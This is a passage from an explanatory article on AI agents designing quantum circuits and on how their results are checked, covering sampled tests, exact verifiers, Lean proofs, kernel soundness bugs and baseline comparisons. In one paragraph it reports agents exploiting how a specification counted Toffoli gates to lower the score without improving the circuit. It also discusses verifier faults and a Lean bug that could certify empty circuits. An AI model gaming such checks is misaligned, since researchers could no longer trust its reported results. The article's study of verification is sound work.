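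The agents' design works out some of the choices from the values that remain. For instance, if one branch always left an even number and the other an odd one, the last bit of the result would show which branch the circuit had taken. Recovering a choice takes gates, so the circuit recovers the choices that need few gates and records the rest. One version adds points on a 256-bit curve with 4,006,673 Toffoli gates and 935 qubits. It has 20 per cent fewer qubits than Google's smaller hidden circuit but about 48 per cent more gates, so its product of gates and qubits is 18 per cent higher. Other versions use fewer gates and more qubits.

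The evaluator follows one bit string and its sign through the circuit, as the kickmix simulator does. For point addition, 林 found in the public code that the evaluator draws 100,000 random inputs and accepts a circuit with at most 20 failures, or 0.02 per cent. A run fails if the output, the phase or the state of the workspace is wrong. A circuit that failed on 0.04 per cent of inputs would pass this test about once in 2,700 attempts. Some of the other tasks also allow a few failures.

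The design deliberately uses this allowance by stopping after 533 rounds, so it gives wrong answers on the rare inputs that need more. A Lean proof in the project's repository shows that 590 rounds are always enough. In Shor's algorithm the inputs are spread almost evenly over the points of the curve, so random sampling is a fair test of how often the circuit gives wrong answers. The proof also covers the recovery of earlier choices, but it does not cover the circuit itself or its gate count. The tests check the circuit, and the evaluator counts the gates.

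*Reducing the arithmetic cost of quantum derivative pricing with language-model circuit design* (2026) describes a later attempt to guard against circuits that suit only the tests used in the search. The researchers organised their search as Gu and colleagues had and held back a random seed for some of the tests. They wrote their validation program after seeing the search scores but froze it before the final tests. They warn that their runs do not show how reliably a repeated search would succeed.

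### Exact checks and a faulty verifier

Crichigno and Flammia, of the quantum software company Phasecraft, wanted checks with no sampling error. They chose three problems for which an ordinary computer can check exactly whether a solution is valid, and had agents built on Claude models compete on them. Between 28 August and 9 October 2026 they accepted 19 submissions.

One problem is how to represent electrons on qubits. An encoding assigns each basic electron operator a string of the gates X, Y and Z and the identity, with one symbol per qubit. It is valid if every pair of strings anticommutes, meaning that reversing the order in which the two are multiplied changes the sign of the product. A lattice of 225 sites requires 450 strings, which form 101,025 pairs, and the verifier checks every pair. The score is the number of qubits each term of the energy operator acts on, added up over all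 the terms.

The best submission scores 10,749, which is 37 per cent lower than the standard Jordan–Wigner encoding's 17,025 but only 11 per cent lower than the 12,020 of another standard encoding.

In the layout problem, a circuit can apply a gate only to neighbouring qubits on a grid, so it has to move qubits with swaps. The verifier replays the whole schedule and checks that the right qubits are next to each other at each gate. On a grid of 64 qubits, the agents' circuits used about 540 swaps on average, compared with 2,016 in a standard design. That design brings every pair of qubits together whether or not they interact, and Crichigno and Flammia found before the competition that a simple greedy rule beats it. The agents' circuits take more layers of gates, because the score counted only swaps.

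The remaining problem is to build circuits from controlled-NOTs and phase rotations, where each rotation must act on a particular XOR of the inputs. The standard construction builds each XOR, applies the rotation, and then undoes the steps that built the XOR. The best submission instead produces all the required XORs in a single sequence that ends with the bits in the required arrangement. For one target on eight qubits, this takes 25 controlled-NOTs instead of 73.

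The verifier runs these circuits on all 256 bit strings and checks every output and phase. This also covers superpositions, because a linear map's action on bit strings determines its action on any combination of them. An exhaustive search also confirmed that the submitted circuits for up to four qubits are the smallest possible. However, the submission stores one circuit for each target, so it does not provide a method for new targets.

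An exact check can still test the wrong thing. Before opening each competition, Crichigno and Flammia tested the evaluator on a case with a known solution, deliberately broken solutions and published results. An agent had written the evaluators, and these tests exposed faults in two of them. The first verifier for the rotation circuits compared only phases, so it would have accepted a circuit that used half the resources by leaving its XORs in place instead of undoing them.

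The evaluator for electron encodings had left out parts of the energy operator. The same trial also showed that a supposedly optimal published score of 237 for the Jordan–Wigner encoding on a 3 × 3 lattice could be improved. A search of all 362,880 orderings found one with a score of 201.

After these corrections, Crichigno and Flammia froze the evaluators and tied every score to a hash of the frozen files. No accepted submission exploited a fault. The system kept no record of rejected submissions, so failed attempts to exploit one cannot be ruled out.

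Exact checks also work for much larger circuits that contain only Clifford gates, which an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently. In *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026), a language model writes programs that produce such circuits for physical qubits. An exhaustive check tests whether each circuit is fault-tolerant, meaning that it still works when some of its parts fail.

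### Rewriting rules that preserve correctness

Older optimisers use rewriting rules that need no separate check and work on circuits of any size, such as deleting two Hadamard gates in a row because they cancel out. AlphaTensor-Quantum, a reinforcement-learning system that Google DeepMind described in 2025, applied a related idea to T gates. It represented part of a circuit as a three-dimensional array and searched for a smaller set of simple terms that add up to exactly that array. An exact match guarantees an equivalent circuit, apart from Clifford gates.

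The best electron encodings in Crichigno and Flammia's competition came from a search of this kind. Each move picks a Pauli string P, finds the strings in the encoding that anticommute with P, and multiplies each of them by P. Pairs of strings that anticommuted before the move still anticommute afterwards, so the encoding remains valid whatever P is. The agent can therefore try many moves and check only the score.

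Such a search can get stuck because it can reach a better design only through a series of permitted moves. On a lattice of 169 sites, an agent tried every two-qubit move on an already optimised encoding and found only one that improved it. A wider set of about 47,000 moves, chosen from the encoding's own strings, contained a three-qubit move that improved an encoding that no two-qubit move could improve. Rewriting also cannot exploit a permitted error, because its rules preserve a circuit's exact action, so it could not reduce 590 rounds of divsteps to 533.

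### One proof for many multiplication circuits

A proof can also cover a whole family of designs in advance. *Formally verified harness for Shor's order finding algorithm with O(n^(2+ε)) gate cost* (Suresh, Courtney and colleagues, 17 November 2026) does this for factoring. It cites the Google work and presents ForShor, a Lean development with an accompanying public competition.

Order finding is the quantum part of Shor's factoring algorithm. Given numbers a and N, it finds the smallest positive r for which aʳ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For a = 2 and N = 15, r is 4, because 2⁴ = 16 is the first power of 2 that leaves a remainder of 1. Most of the gates are used for multiplication. The number of multiplications is proportional to n, the number of bits in N, and long multiplication uses about n² gates for each, so the total number of gates grows roughly as n³.

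A faster method splits each number into pieces. To multiply 23 by 14, for instance, one can calculate 2 × 1 = 2, 3 × 4 = 12 and (2 + 3) × (1 + 4) = 25. The middle part of the answer is 25 − 2 − 12 = 11, and the result is 200 + 110 + 12 = 322. This takes three small multiplications instead of four. Splitting each number into k pieces takes 2k − 1 multiplications instead of k², and the circuit can split the pieces again.

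In 2024 Gregory Kahanamoku-Meyer and Norman Yao turned this method into a quantum circuit that stores the product as a phase. With suitable choices of k, the gate count for order finding grows as n^(2+ε), where ε can be as small as the designer likes.

More pieces mean fewer multiplications but more additions, and the sums need extra bits. A competitor in ForShor submits a policy that sets the number of pieces for each range of register sizes and lists the additions, sign changes and shifts that prepare each smaller multiplication. The competitor must also prove in Lean that the policy is legitimate, including that the registers hold the right sums before each small multiplication, that no shift discards a nonzero bit, and that every register returns to its original value.

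Suresh and colleagues have already proved that any legitimate policy gives a correct order-finding algorithm, with guarantees on its success probability and approximation error. They also proved a bound on the growth of the gate count and showed that the translation into a detailed circuit preserves the algorithm. These results hold whether a person or an AI agent wrote the policy. To compare policies at a particular size, the competition uses a formula for the number of T gates and exports the circuit to Qualtran, a software library for estimating quantum resources.

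AI has a smaller part here than in the Google work. People designed the algorithm, and agents can only arrange its recursion. For simple policies, a conventional program can do this without AI. When N has 2,048 bits, it finds the best arrangement in 5.6 seconds if numbers can be split only into two pieces, and in about four minutes if they can be split into up to three. With up to eight pieces, Suresh and colleagues estimate that proving the best known arrangement optimal would take 3.2 × 10⁵¹ core-hours, so agents could look for good arrangements without proving them optimal.

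The narrow format is partly meant to help human readers. Suresh and colleagues worry that agents may produce correct results faster than researchers can understand them, and policies are much easier to compare with each other than arbitrary circuits are. But the format also means that an agent cannot submit a different multiplication algorithm, however good, without new proofs.

### Speed, coverage and scale

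No efficient method is likely to check every quantum circuit. Deciding whether two circuits do the same thing is QMA-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a quantum computer can check quickly. Testing therefore restricts the gates a circuit can use, rewriting restricts the changes that can be made to it, and ForShor restricts its design. Shirobokov and colleagues give the agents more freedom but require them to supply a proof with every circuit.

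| Check | Circuits it can handle | Inputs covered | Example of scale | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests (Khattar and colleagues) | Kickmix | A sample | 86 million gates, 102,400 inputs | Can miss rare failures |
| Exact checks (Crichigno and Flammia) | Controlled-NOTs and phase rotations | All | 8 qubits | Work grows exponentially with qubits |
| Rewriting | Any with known rules | All | Any size, if the rules apply | Confined to designs the rules can reach |
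| General proof (Suresh and colleagues) | One multiplication scheme | All, for every n | Factoring 2,048-bit numbers | Agents choose only the policy |
| Proof for each design (Shirobokov and colleagues) | Clifford and T gates, with measurements | All that the specification includes | 6,033 qubits, 10¹¹ T gates | Every new design needs a new proof |

Testing is fast enough to guide a search at every step. Khattar and colleagues' software builds the 86-million-gate circuit in under five seconds and runs all 102,400 tests in about 150 seconds on one processor core. An agent can try a rough idea, find which outputs are wrong and revise it without explaining why the new version should work. If the agent relies on proofs instead, it has to complete one before it can accept a design.

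Tests also catch errors in human work. In *Validation of Quantum Elliptic Curve Point Addition Circuits*, Papa (2025) used classical simulation and unit tests to find four inconsistencies in the best published work on such circuits.

For arithmetic, testing is often enough. A simulator can try every input when the register is small, and random tests on a larger register can estimate a failure rate that would be hard to prove. For example, proving that 533 rounds of divsteps succeed on 99.98 per cent of inputs would probably require detailed knowledge of how the rare cases are distributed, but a simulator can estimate the rate in a short run. A small failure rate is acceptable if the inputs in use resemble the tested ones and someone can check the final answer.

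Simulations of matter are harder to test because much of their circuitry lies outside the kickmix set. Khattar and colleagues met this problem in a competition task based on the same type of chemistry circuit as the one for cytochrome P450. Their verifier tests the lookup of rotation angles 64 times at every address, forwards and in reverse. It cannot test the steps that prepare superpositions, so it uses formulas to estimate the resources they need. The task also sets minimum values for two quantities derived from the energy operator, to stop competitors from lowering the score with a degenerate approximation. The Lean theorem for P450, by contrast, covers the complete circuit and the error in its energy estimate.

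Proof is also better when a rare failure would matter, when nobody can check the final answer, or when the claim covers inputs of every size, as in the search problem. But testing can still be used during the search for a circuit, as the arcsine example showed.

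## What the proofs do not establish

The Lean theorems describe the agents' circuits on a perfect quantum computer, with costs counted as the specifications prescribe. They do not cover Lean itself, the choice of specifications, the earlier designs used for comparison, or the machines that would run the circuits.

### Lean itself

All five results depend on Lean's kernel. The proofs may also use three axioms that mathematicians rely on routinely. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another lets a user merge related objects into one, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. The third is the axiom of choice, which the molecule proof uses to define rotation angles without calculating them.

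Lean can also check a calculation by running compiled code, which is faster than using the kernel but requires trusting the compiler as well. Such proofs depend on an additional axiom, so the external verifier rejects them. The kernel therefore had to check even the energy calculation for the 3,000-determinant trial state of cytochrome P450.

The kernel has had soundness bugs, which let it accept a proof of a false statement. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found one in July 2026 with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required running malicious code in the same process as the kernel. The bug did not affect the Comparator, the Lean tool that the external verifier uses to check finished proofs from untrusted authors.

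A more serious bug came to light the same week. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which holds that halving even numbers and replacing each odd n with 3n + 1 eventually leads from any positive whole number to 1. Lean accepted the "disproof" because its kernel had failed to check some arguments in nested definitions, such as a tree whose nodes hold lists of trees. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of False, a statement from which every other statement follows. Lean's developers say they released a fix within an hour of his report, in an account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

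The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that this bug also worked through the Comparator. On an unpatched version, an agent could have used the bug to certify an empty circuit as a solution to any of the five problems. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists a second bug that affected Comparator users, which was fixed in August, and several bugs that did not affect them.

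A second, independent checker makes it harder for a false proof to be accepted, but not impossible. The checker nanoda, for example, applies the same logical rules as Lean with different code, and it did not have the July bug. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit the Lean bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda at the same time. Shirobokov and colleagues mention the Comparator in describing their external verifier, but they do not mention a second checker.

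Errors outside the kernel can also mislead users. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying check marks beside a nonsensical proof. The cause was a flaw in a function that cuts up strings, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

Probably none of the Google results depends on such a bug. An agent with a proof of False could have submitted a circuit with no gates, whereas the resources required by the accepted circuits fell gradually. In the molecule problem, the largest single reduction was 34 per cent, and the researchers could explain where it came from. The paper also appeared three months after the August fixes.

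Shirobokov and colleagues released their proofs. Running them through a current version of Lean and a second checker would be a stronger test than repeating the external verifier's check. No outside group appears to have published such a check yet, but the paper is less than four weeks old.

### Whether the specifications are right

Repeating the check would not reveal a mistake in the specification, because every checker would start from the same mistaken statement. People have to read the specification and judge whether it describes the intended problem.

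Separating what people must read from what Lean can check can make human review more manageable. Shirobokov and colleagues compare their approach with K. Endo's *Reducing Trust Cost in Quantum Application Development Using AI* (October 2026), which uses this separation to reduce the human "trust cost" of AI-generated circuits. Zhang and colleagues' framework, Lean-QuantumAlg, also relies on it. In the Google project, the researchers had to review only the physical model and the rules for counting the resources a circuit uses, however long the agents' proofs were.

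*The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) gives two reasons to trust a formal definition. Someone other than its author may have reviewed it, or people may have used it enough that a mistake would have shown up. The Google library has some support of the second kind, because all five problems use it and it includes proofs that its definitions behave as expected. One proof shows that its classical-quantum states are equivalent to those of Feng and Ying. Another shows that a weakest precondition gives exactly the right probability for every program. A wrong rule for measurements would probably have made one of these proofs fail.

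The energy operators have less support, because each appears in only one problem. Nicholas Rubin and Guang Hao Low, who led the earlier fusion and P450 work, co-wrote the Google paper. Their involvement makes it more likely that the specifications match the published models, but it is not an outside review.

The agents exposed some faults in the specifications. In one case, they exploited the way a specification counted Toffoli gates to lower the count without improving the circuit, and the researchers revised the specification. The energy window in the P450 specification is there to rule out a circuit with no gates. Researchers can notice faults like these because the gate count falls for no good reason.

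A wrong physical constant is harder to notice, because the resource count may still look plausible. One example is the mismatch between ångströms and Bohr radii in the earlier work on the light-sensitive molecule. Lean would accept a correct proof for a box of either width, and only someone who knows the chemistry can decide which width is right for the problem.

A specification can also leave out something important. *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026), posted on Hacker News by bumbledraven, describes two bugs found around a verified program, although the verified code itself was sound. One bug allowed a denial-of-service attack, and the proof did not cover it because nobody had specified the relevant behaviour. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports compiled programs.

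The specifications for the fusion and molecule problems leave out two steps, preparing the starting state and making the final measurement. For fusion, Shirobokov and colleagues judge that both steps require negligible computation. For the molecule, they cite an estimate that simulating the motion takes orders of magnitude more computation than preparing the state. These estimates are reasonable grounds for leaving the steps out, but Lean has not checked them.

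The fusion theorem also limits the error in the final quantum state but not in the stopping power. A state error of 0.01 can shift the average of a measured quantity by up to 1 per cent of its range. If the alpha particle travels parallel to an edge of the cube, its register covers a kinetic energy range of about 480 hartrees, so the average could be wrong by up to 4.8 hartrees. A standard formula for the drag from free electrons suggests that the particle loses roughly 40 hartrees during the longest run. The actual error is probably much smaller, and reducing the limit on the state error to 0.0001 would take few extra walk steps, but guaranteeing the stopping power would require a different theorem.

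Google DeepMind warns about the same gap in *Formal Papers*, its collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean. The kernel has checked the proofs, but people still need to verify whether the Lean statements match the originals. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) reports that the collection contains 27,939 papers. Some of the proofs assume known results, called "megatheorems" in the project, that nobody has yet proved in Lean. The quantum project avoids two of these weaknesses because people wrote its theorem statements and its verifier rejects extra axioms.

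Researchers are also working on ways to audit Lean statements. *ProofVMM* (2026), which proposes a maturity model for such audits, cites work on certifying that a formal statement means the same as its ordinary-language version. Such certification could catch translation errors, but not a physical model that was already wrong before it was formalized.

### The reduction factors

A reduction factor is the cost of the baseline divided by the cost of the agents' circuit, and the Lean proofs certify only the cost of the agents' circuit. Shirobokov and colleagues calculated the baseline costs from published formulas and tables, so the 290-fold reduction is an estimate.

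Their main argument for these estimates is that they strengthened several baselines before the comparison. This lowered their own advantage from 11.2 to 8.2 for the molecule and from about 5.2 to 2.5 for P450.

Some baselines also leave out resources that the Lean theorems include. The P450 baseline, for example, omits the gates needed to approximate rotations when preparing superpositions. Including these resources in the baselines would increase the agents' advantage.

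Correcting the box width and the missing swaps would reduce the factor for the molecule to 5.9. Other changes might reduce the factor for the arcsine to 100 or less. The arcsine factor is the least certain because nobody has rebuilt the whole 2018 circuit with current methods.

Formalising the baselines would partly resolve this. If someone wrote the earlier molecule circuit in Lean under the same specification, they would have to resolve the unit mismatch and the missing swaps to complete the proof. Both circuits would then have certified resource counts. But no such proof could show that the chosen baseline was the best design available, because that depends on a search of the literature.

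The factors also do not show how close the agents' circuits are to the best possible ones. For the search problem, mathematicians have proved limits on how slowly the number of rounds can grow with the length of the list, but these limits do not rule out better constants. Shirobokov and colleagues give no lower limits on Q·T for the other four problems.

### When Q·T is the wrong measure

The spacetime cost Q·T suits machines that use the surface code, as long as they produce magic states for T gates at a fixed rate. The surface code is an error-correcting code that stores each logical qubit in a patch of physical qubits on a flat grid. The machine makes neighbouring patches interact by merging and splitting them, and it prepares the magic states in other areas of the grid, called factories.

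With more factories, the machine can apply several T gates at once. The running time then depends on the T depth, the number of successive layers of T gates. Ten T gates on ten different qubits can form a single layer, while ten on the same qubit may need ten layers. The extra factories and their connections also take up space.

Shirobokov and colleagues accept that a different measure, the number of qubits times the T depth, may suit such machines better. Their cost theorems do not bound the T depth, and a circuit designed for a low Q·T may score poorly on this measure. In the fusion circuit, for example, all the subroutines share one workspace, so two that need the same qubits cannot run at the same time.

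Q·T would overstate the resources needed to store idle logical qubits on some other machines. Some error-correcting codes, called quantum low-density parity-check codes, can store idle logical qubits in fewer physical qubits than the surface code needs. Long-range connections can also make it easier to keep idle qubits apart from the ones in use. This matters for the fusion circuit because 91 per cent of its logical qubits store particles, and many of those are probably idle at any given moment.

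Shirobokov and colleagues reply that all three scientific circuits use fewer qubits and fewer T gates than their baselines. The circuits therefore need fewer resources by any measure that depends only on these two numbers and increases with both. The size of the advantage depends on the measure, as these figures show. The last column gives qubits more weight, as a designer might for an early machine with few qubits.

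| Circuit | Qubits alone | T gates alone | Q·T | Q²·T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping power in fusion fuel | 1.30 | 9.1 | 11.8 | 15.4 |
| Light-sensitive molecule | 1.03 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Cytochrome P450 | 1.44 | 1.72 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

The reply does not cover T depth, because a circuit with fewer T gates can still have more layers. It also assumes that Clifford gates are negligible. In the P450 circuit, controlled-NOTs read the rotation angles from the one-hot register. If about half of the stored angle bits are 1, reading all 57 angles once takes about 134,000 controlled-NOTs when written out directly, compared with 27,402 T gates in a typical walk step. These controlled-NOTs could take up most of the running time on a machine that had to carry out each one separately. The comparison with the baseline might still change little, because loading the angles from the baseline's table takes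 a similar number of controlled-NOTs.

### What hardware the circuits need

Shirobokov and colleagues compare the circuits with two projected classes of machine: a medium-term machine with about 1,000 logical qubits that would run about 10⁹ T gates, and an application-scale machine with about 10,000 that would run about 10¹¹ T gates. The limits are uncertain, so the table gives the range of estimates for each class.

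| Machine or circuit | Logical qubits | T gates |
|---|---|---|
| **Medium-term machine** | 500 to 2,000 | 3 × 10⁸ to 3 × 10⁹ |
| P450, baseline | 481 | 2.26 × 10⁹ |
| P450, agents' circuit | 333 | 1.31 × 10⁹ |
| **Application-scale machine** | 5,000 to 20,000 | 3 × 10¹⁰ to 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Fusion, baseline | 5,650 | 9.59 × 10¹¹ |
| Fusion, agents' circuit | 4,338 | 1.06 × 10¹¹ |
| Molecule, baseline | 6,198 | 8.04 × 10¹¹ |
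| Molecule, agents' circuit | 6,033 | 1.00 × 10¹¹ |

The savings matter most for the fusion and molecule circuits. Their baselines exceed the highest estimate for an application-scale machine, while the agents' circuits are close to the middle of the range. The fusion figures are averages, but even the longest run, with about 1.9 × 10¹¹ T gates, is below the highest estimate. The more capable medium-term machines would already be able to run the P450 baseline, so the agents' circuit reduces the resources the calculation needs but does not allow an earlier class of machine to run it.

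None of the three circuits would run on the first error-corrected machines, which researchers expect to perform roughly a million operations. The P450 circuit has about 1,300 times that many T gates, and the other two have about 100,000 times that many. The arcsine circuit, with 100 qubits and 3,698 T gates, is far smaller, but it is only a component. A useful algorithm would need other steps and might call it many times.

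Error correction would also have to be extremely reliable, because the Lean theorems assume that every gate works perfectly. The expected number of errors in a run is roughly Q·T times the probability that one logical qubit fails during one step. To expect fewer than one error per run, this probability would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻¹² for P450 and 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the molecule. The allowed error of 0.01 in the molecule theorem does not include such failures.

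Running times could also be long, and the specifications set no limit on them. At one T gate every ten microseconds, for example, the P450 circuit would take less than four hours, but simulating one femtosecond of the molecule's motion would take about 12 days. An average fusion run would also take about 12 days, and all 500 runs would take almost 17 years on one machine. Parallel factories or several machines could shorten this.

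Shirobokov and colleagues propose extending the specifications to cover the error-correcting code, the movement of qubits and their physical layout. Agents could then design a circuit and its layout together, and the cost theorem could count physical resources on a particular kind of machine. Someone would still have to check that the specification matched the real machine.
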